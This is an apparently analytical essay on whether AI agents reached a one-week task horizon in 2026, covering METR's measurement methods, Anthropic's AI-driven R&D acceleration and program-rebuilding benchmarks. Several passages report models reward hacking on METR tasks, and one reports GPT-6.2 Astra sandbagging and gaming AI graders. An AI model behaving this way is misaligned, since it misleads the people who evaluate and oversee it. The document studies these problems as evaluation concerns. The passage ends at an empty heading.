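Nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly, so Whitfill and colleagues estimate it by subtraction. They divide the growth rate of the horizon by γ to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtract the growth rate of training compute. They attribute the remainder to better algorithms. They estimate this progress at about 3.5x a year, close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, but with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x.

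Because the interval is so wide, the threefold improvement in the example is little more than a convenient guess. The same subtraction for a four-month trend, with γ still at 0.45 and compute growing fivefold, implies that algorithms improved about 20-fold a year, which is inside the interval but nearly seven times the figure in the example. "Algorithms" here covers everything that makes a model more capable without more training compute, including reinforcement learning gains. A faster trend could therefore come from better algorithms in the ordinary sense, a new way of using the training budget, or longer reasoning when the model runs.

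Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress also treats the two as more separate than they are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, a design that divides a model into specialised parts saves only about 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, slower compute growth also reduces the value of ideas that researchers already have. Davidson is writing about whether software research could accelerate without more chips. He guesses that the effect on that question is small, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months and compute changes little in that time. Over a two-year extrapolation, compute changes much more, by a factor of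 25 if it grows fivefold a year.

### More compute for each task

Much of the computing power that companies bought in 2025 and 2026 was well suited to running agents. Epoch's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words or code) of earlier material in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. This resembles an agent in the middle of a long job, which must keep its earlier commands and their results in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, by this measure, the capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the same year that peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

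The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak speed. Blackwell's biggest improvements were in memory and the connections between chips, which long contexts depend on heavily. The index is a calculation, however, and when Epoch tested one of these chips with the model Kimi K3, the chip delivered only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch also expects growth to slow. Calculated capacity per chip rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, and the next step should multiply it by about 2.2.

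Total capacity doesn't show how much computation each task received, because the number of users and agents grew too. Spending inside OpenAI, where researchers have the best access to agents, is a narrower but more direct indication. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Spending rose while the work agents could already do was getting cheaper. Epoch research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

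If extra inference compute caused much of the recent growth in time horizons, that growth will be harder to sustain than growth from better training. A company can raise its spending per task from one dollar to a hundred fairly quickly, but another hundredfold increase would make the agent more expensive than the engineer. *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that inference scaling was the main cause of recent progress, and infers that, if so, growth would soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

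### Did the gains from reinforcement learning run out?

The same post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning could not keep growing faster than the training budget. In a hypothetical case where reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget and its share grows tenfold each year, it would take up 10% after one year and the whole budget after two.

Some evidence supports the premise. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and METR's suite consists of such tasks, so a burst of this training should raise measured time horizons considerably. The post also points out that developers achieved the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 without increasing their compute spending any faster than before. In effect, they gained about two years of progress at the old pace by using the same budget better, as one would expect from a new method that was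 still cheap to expand.

The slowdown didn't appear on schedule, at least through October 2026. The 129-day trend that Malo and colleagues fitted that month shows no sign of it, though their fit would be slow to reveal a bend because it leaves out the newest and strongest models. Benchmark scores cover later models. In its assessment of Anthropic, which included models from as late as October, METR estimated that they were improving faster than in 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that reading doesn't show a slowdown either.

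This counts against the predicted date more than against the reasoning, though the prediction also allowed for 2027. Published data don't separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to better algorithms or AI assistance, so the gains from reinforcement learning may have shrunk while gains from something else replaced them.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in August and September 2026, but the effect of a one-month delay would be too small to detect in METR's estimates. If every later model came out a month late, the best horizon on a given date would be only about 15% below a trend that doubles every 129 days. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half of METR's estimate to more than twice it. Any delay would also show up only when the affected models came out. The pauses did not stop all development. The Indian Express' *How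 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown. They thought AI systems would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the step from there to a month. On that view, such automation would do little to speed up the arrival of a one-week agent, because a week of work is itself tens of hours. By late 2026, there was evidence that automation had begun to speed up AI research sooner than they expected, though the size of the effect was disputed.

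The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

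METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

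Whether the speedup was 1.4 or 1.9 times changes the forecast date by only about two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 131-day doubling time gives a one-week horizon in December 2026. If horizons had sped up as much as the index, they would have reached a week in November at 1.1 times the old pace, in August at 1.4 times, or in June at 1.9 times. But horizons may not follow the index, whose parts don't always rise together. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's model led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

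METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain, and thinks other factors probably influenced the start in late 2025. AI helped mostly as an assistant to researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index favours easily checked tasks and that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

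Outsiders can't properly check any of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public with a benchmark estimate that ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, and METR's assurance that the redacted evidence supports a figure near the middle.

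### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published statements were more cautious than METR's. In August 2026, it acknowledged in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

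In late September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz reports, and the document for the smaller Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it was not yet claiming a sustained doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes the middle position that Anthropic's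 mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version.

Most of this disagreement is over the difference between perhaps 1.5 and 2, which is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements. The baseline also matters, because if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, its recent progress could be double its own earlier rate but less than double the industry's.

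### How much faster would researchers have to work?

To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that progress also depends on training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up, so all the acceleration has to come from researchers finding better algorithms. With the round numbers used earlier, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.5 times as fast as before to double the growth of effective compute. (Cotra's own figures give 2.5 to 3 times.) Finding new algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or about 12-fold with the round numbers.

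After allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold increase in labour and notes that this fits informal polls at Anthropic, in which users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. An overall speed-up of 1.4 would require only a fourfold increase in labour. If labour accounts for two-thirds of algorithmic research, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, doubling the overall speed would require about a sixfold increase instead of a 12-fold one.

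The amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce gives another way to estimate the increase in labour. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged about eight times as much code per person per day as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa describes this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

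Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about 17%, by Cotra's method and the round numbers. A fourfold gain in output would speed it up by about 40%, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier Anthropic model, called a fourfold gain very unlikely. Staff surveys can't settle how large the gain is. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for relying on one, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

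A separate dispute is whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops, in which better AI improves the research that produces the next AI. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one step for a 1% change in the step before. In a hypothetical example, a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that adds another 4%, which in turn adds 1.6%, and so on, until the total gain levels off at about 17%. The process would sustain itself only if each round added at least as much as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation in September 2026 put the loops below that point, though apparently getting stronger.

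This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double the pace of progress for a time without starting a self-reinforcing process, especially if more chips and more spending on agents keep adding to the effect. The paper also distinguishes narrow improvement, on the benchmarks used in AI research, from broad improvement on economically valuable work. Narrow improvement might be enough for agents to complete a week of work with checkable results several months sooner, but a week of an engineer's ordinary work would also require broad improvement.

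## What task lengths were measured in 2026?

Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon in METR's January 2026 table, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a press account that relies on the technology news site The Information, reports that in November METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If that figure is right, agents could complete week-long tasks with checkable results at a 50% success rate before the deadline, but none of the year's measurements is precise enough to make this certain.

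The table compares METR's main results with the 40 hours of the forecast.

| Model | METR's result | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Where 40 hours falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January, TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | above the interval |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February, corrected in March, TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | inside the interval |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May, TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper end | not ruled out |
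| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on scoring | too dependent on scoring to use | between the two lower values |
| GPT-6 Astra | November, TH2 | about a work week, according to Faisal | none in Faisal's account | close to the estimate |

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the longest tasks in the suite

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February. After a correction in March, its 50% horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee pointed out that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Taken literally, the estimates implied that horizons were doubling about twice as fast as the forecast required. Lee was reluctant to take them literally because METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artifact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely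 noisy."

The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than 2.5 times the bottom. The interval is lopsided because a solved task is evidence that the horizon is long, but only failed tasks can show where it ends, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and the model's fitted curve still gives it about a 37% chance of success at that length.

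Only 31 of the suite's tasks take eight hours or more. METR noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling its tasks. If a sample leaves out several of the long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted success curve stays high and crosses 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

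This interval includes 40 hours, so in early 2026 METR could not rule out that the best agent already had a one-week horizon. It also could not rule out that the best agent's horizon was still about five hours, METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Extrapolating the same curve past the end of the data gives a 40-hour task about a 33% chance of success. If this estimate is roughly right, a single finished week-long project is weak evidence of a one-week horizon.

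### The March correction

METR corrected how it fitted the curves. The fitting software finds the horizon *h* and the slope β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, but METR's version had also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often use this technique, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise. Here it was a mistake, and it made every curve a little too flat.

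For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak model, the estimate tends to be too short. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

Extrapolations from Claude Opus 4.5 to a one-week horizon therefore started from a figure that was probably somewhat too high. Lowering that figure by 20%, a small correction by METR's standards, would delay the central date for reaching 40 hours by six weeks on a trend that doubles every 131 days. The date would move from December 2026 to January 2027, past the deadline.

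### How the analysis changes the 12 hours

After fixing the penalty, METR examined which other choices in its method affected the results. Most of the reasonable alternatives shortened the horizons of the strongest models. The next table shows their effects on Claude Opus 4.6. Its last column shows when horizons would reach 40 hours if they doubled every 131 days from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

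| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Change | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours | | September 2026 |
| All task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | −10 to −15% | October 2026 |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | −30% | November 2026 |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | −36% | December 2026 |
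| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | −40% | December 2026 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | −56% | February 2027 |

With any one of these changes, the forecast stays on track, though sometimes by a margin of only a few days. Leaving out the public tasks and also adjusting for noise would make it fail. All the values are inside METR's original interval, so they are consistent with 12 hours, but the best single estimate could easily be a third lower.

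#### Failures on very easy tasks

METR's standard curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter. If it gives an agent a 99.9% chance on a trivial task and the agent fails, that failure adds −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, to the negative log-likelihood, which the fitting software minimizes. A failure on a task with an even chance adds −ln(0.5), or about 0.7. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts about ten times as much as a failure near the horizon, and the software flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty.

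METR took Claude Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper, starting high and dropping sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. On the steeper curve, the chance of success on a 40-hour task is about 20% instead of 33%.

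METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others average the success rates of tasks of similar length instead of using a fixed curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5.

To compare the methods, METR predicted the results on each family of tasks from the results on the others. The predictions were best when every model had the same slope, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The shared slope puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours and 20 minutes, and its better predictions are a fairly good reason to prefer this lower figure.

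#### A handful of research problems

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but about 15% are public. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but shortens it by nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Almost all of that difference comes from the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. On one problem, which involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86% and from 50% to 100%.

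METR thinks the results are probably legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the newer model on these problems, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of the problems involve making something faster or better, and Claude Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work in general. METR also thinks the large change shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, the 12-hour horizon depends partly on how many optimization problems METR happened to include among its longest tasks.

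#### Uncertain task lengths

METR estimated that the durations of 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

With random errors of this size, the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be overestimated. Suppose many tasks take about 10 hours and very few take 30. A task listed at 30 hours is then more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than a real 30-hour one, but an agent that solves it gets credit for 30 hours.

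To estimate how errors in the task lengths affect the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, refitted the curves and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extrapolated from those changes to a hypothetical suite with no error, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes.

The method gives only a rough correction. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%, so METR cannot rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction.

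As a simpler check, METR treated every task listed at more than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons. But with the cap, a horizon of 10 or 11 hours is longer than any task in the data, so the check can't confirm the higher figure either.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis counted failed human attempts, which METR's March analysis did not, and this raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's adjustment for noise lowered them by about as much. Multiplying the two adjustments would be wrong because both change the same task lengths, but they are a reason not to treat the lowest figures in the table as the most realistic.

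ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Both analyses therefore leave the choice of tasks as the main problem. METR says this choice often changes estimates by a factor of two in either direction, and better statistics cannot make up for a lack of long tasks.

### Results beyond 16 hours

METR added GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart in April. On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a result of "at least 16 hours." It also put a notice on the chart that day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite.

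The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so the true horizon could be 20 hours, 40 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, which is less than six months at 131 days per doubling. Even if the true horizon was only just above 16 hours, a model on that trend would reach 40 hours, a working week, in the autumn. The measurement therefore made it look more likely that agents would reach a week by the end of 2026.

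GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was harder still to measure. METR's June estimate of its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs that involved reward hacking. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures generally raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings.

Scoring a cheating run as a failure can underestimate an agent that might have done the task honestly, but scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it never did. The stricter scoring makes more sense for this forecast, because an engineer who rigs the tests has not completed a week of work. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol was well short of 40 hours and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

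The published series also has gaps, so a model missing from it may have a longer horizon than any model it includes. In the summer, METR still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks break and need repair.

### Measuring work in dollars

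METR also tried a measure called the expenditure horizon, which does not depend on passing or failing. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The costs include human labour, running the agent and computing time for experiments.

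The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR considers this estimate very uncertain, partly because the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

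Six models then tried to improve the record of March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that people would need about 16 hours to achieve the first gain and 24 hours to achieve the second. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

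The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000 before any computing time, so the best agent stopped being good value at a little over half a week's pay. This test is harder than METR's usual one because the starting point was already highly optimized and an agent gets no credit for a result that people could have bought more cheaply. It also covers only one task, so it is a poor basis for a general horizon.

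The Decoder also reports that METR had seen the same pattern in earlier tests, where agents were quicker than people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as the work became harder and the budgets grew. An agent may therefore be able to do a week-long task and still be a worse choice than an engineer. METR's 50% horizon does not show whether this is the case, because it leaves out the cost of the agent's attempts.

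### The new suite in November

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first TH2 results, which covered public models and focused on abilities that matter for AI research. The suite's longer tasks addressed the main weakness of TH1.1, because a horizon near 40 hours can be measured only if the model fails some tasks. Some of TH2's open-ended tasks call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people on these.

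According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the task length the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives neither a success rate nor a confidence interval, but METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate, so these probably are too. Newsroom America confirms that some abilities continued to improve exponentially but gives no task length for any model.

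A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, well under the 127 days that the forecast required from the end of 2024. If o1's 39 minutes doubled every 110 days, it would reach 40 hours in September 2026, the month in which OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The two reported figures are therefore consistent with each other and with the forecast's starting point, but they are hardly independent, since METR's trend presumably includes the newest models.

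#### Estimated weeks

Faisal also reports that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is because timing people is expensive. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost $24,000, and doing the same for fifty such tasks costs $1.2 million. These totals are based on attempts of exactly 40 hours and exclude extra attempts to replace the many that would probably fail.

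If the estimates for TH2 are as accurate as those for TH1.1, a task listed at 40 hours has an 80% chance of actually taking between 10 and 160 hours. Across many tasks, errors in both directions partly cancel. But if the estimates are all too high by the same proportion, so that a task listed at 40 hours really takes 28, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is also 30% shorter than reported.

Such an error would be hard to detect. METR checked the accuracy of its older estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and no task in that suite was longer than 30 hours. That check didn't test how well experts can estimate the length of a full week's work, and programmers' estimates for large projects have a reputation for being inaccurate.

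In October, before the new results came out, Nguyen and Fithian recommended publishing horizons with diagnostic plots, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. These plots show whether tasks get harder for agents as the listed human time rises. If they don't, a horizon in hours means little, however many tasks the suite has. METR's November report includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

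#### Is GPT-6 Astra above or below 40 hours?

"About a work week" could describe a central estimate of 36 or 45 hours, so it doesn't show whether the estimate is above or below the forecast's threshold of 40 hours. If the choice of tasks still causes an uncertainty of a factor of two each way, as it often did with TH1.1, an estimate of 40 hours has an interval from 20 to 80. Longer tasks should make the upper end more reliable than it was for Claude Opus 4.6, but the use of estimated human times makes it less reliable.

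Such errors affect the date less than they seem to, because the trend is fast. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon was only 20 hours when OpenAI began to release it in early September, a model on the reported trend would reach 40 hours one doubling later, in the second half of December. If the true horizon was 28 hours, the date would be late October or early November. A one-week horizon would be delayed until 2027 only if the estimate was more than twice the true value or progress slowed in the autumn.

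A rougher estimate from outside METR is similar. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to infer that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates rely on the relation between index scores and METR's horizons for older models. For example, an increase of about five points on Epoch's index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon.

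Todd's method does not use the estimated task lengths in TH2, but it assumes that horizons keep rising with benchmark scores at the old rate, even for tasks longer than any on which that rate has been checked. The top of his range is 40 hours, so even this fairly favourable extrapolation does not put the models clearly past the threshold.

#### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for either. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in late November, nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours, the trend of doubling every 3.6 months would give a leading model released in late November a horizon of nearly 70 hours.

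Measuring GPT-6.2 Astra's horizon may be difficult for the same reason as with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz warns of reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Reward hacking can make a horizon look too long, while sandbagging makes it look too short. Mowshowitz also finds that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. METR would have to review such a model's successful runs closely before a 70-hour horizon meant much.

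## Have agents completed software projects that would take an engineer weeks?

METR's estimates near 40 hours all depend on a curve fitted to many tasks. A more direct test is to give an agent a project that would take an engineer weeks and check whether the result works. Several groups tried this in 2026, and agents finished some of the projects without help. The clearest successes were rebuilds of existing software.

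### Rebuilding programs without the source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark of 25 programs that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in full in June 2026. The agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The targets range from small Unix utilities to interpreters, cryptography software and tools for biologists. Stewart estimates that an engineer would need weeks to months to rebuild the hardest ones without AI.

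The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also has the documentation and some example inputs, but no internet access. Since it never sees the original code, it can't translate the program piece by piece and has to work out the overall structure itself.

Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of test cases, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, but Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent that just stores the answers to the visible ones will fail. The new version is scored on a separate system with no copy of the original, so it can't secretly call the original program. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

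At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

The results behind these averages varied widely between programs. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes more detail from the MirrorCode paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 466*. Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and scored above 99% on four more. They struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

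Ten of the 25 programs are classed as small. If every program counts equally, solving all ten and nothing else would score 40%, so Claude Opus 4.7's 56% implies a success rate of at least 27% on the 15 medium and large programs. The true rate is probably not much higher, because The Decoder reports that the models had little trouble with the small programs. This rate matters more for the forecast than the overall score, since a small utility may not be a week's work.

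The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but according to a passage Clark quotes from the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. The accounts probably differ because the paper sometimes counts a nearly perfect version as a success, as it does for the benchmark's best-known result.

#### The gotree case

That result is a rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The task therefore remains unsolved under the strict rule, though most employers would consider it solved.

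Clark reports that both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its speedrun test, two weeks of an engineer's time costs $12,000, about 48 times the price of the $251 run.

The weak point is the estimate of how long gotree would take a person, because its high end is more than eight times its low end. But the low end is 80 hours, twice the week in the forecast, so gotree would be less than a week's work only if that figure were more than double the true time.

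#### Nineteen days for $2,600

An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. If The Decoder is right that no agent solved a large program, this run also failed, at least by the strict rule. The 19 days are running time and don't show how much work the agent did.

Epoch AI has since set up a leaderboard that would cut off such a run. It allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, drops the small programs, and tests each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. The tests at launch had no time limit, and most attempts had 1 billion tokens. Leaderboard scores are therefore not comparable with the 56%, and a newer model could be much better at rebuilding programs and still score lower.

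#### Did the models remember the code?

All the targets are open-source programs, so the original code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that learned how gotree works during training has an advantage over an engineer starting from scratch.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation explained most of the success. The rebuilds of gotree in other languages are also weak evidence against memorisation, because an agent can't copy remembered Go code into another language line by line. But it could still remember the overall design, which is a large part of the work in a project like this. Epoch AI accepts that memorisation may have raised the scores, but expects the ability to carry over to code the models haven't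 seen.

A similar benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 public tasks in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and a description of its behaviour. Vals AI, which runs models on it, finds that the top models pass at least half of the hidden tests on most tasks. On many tasks at least one model passes 95% of the tests, but only some tasks have been solved completely. Here too, agents often complete most of a task without finishing it, so the result depends heavily on whether partial solutions count.

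### A set of tasks that agents mostly failed

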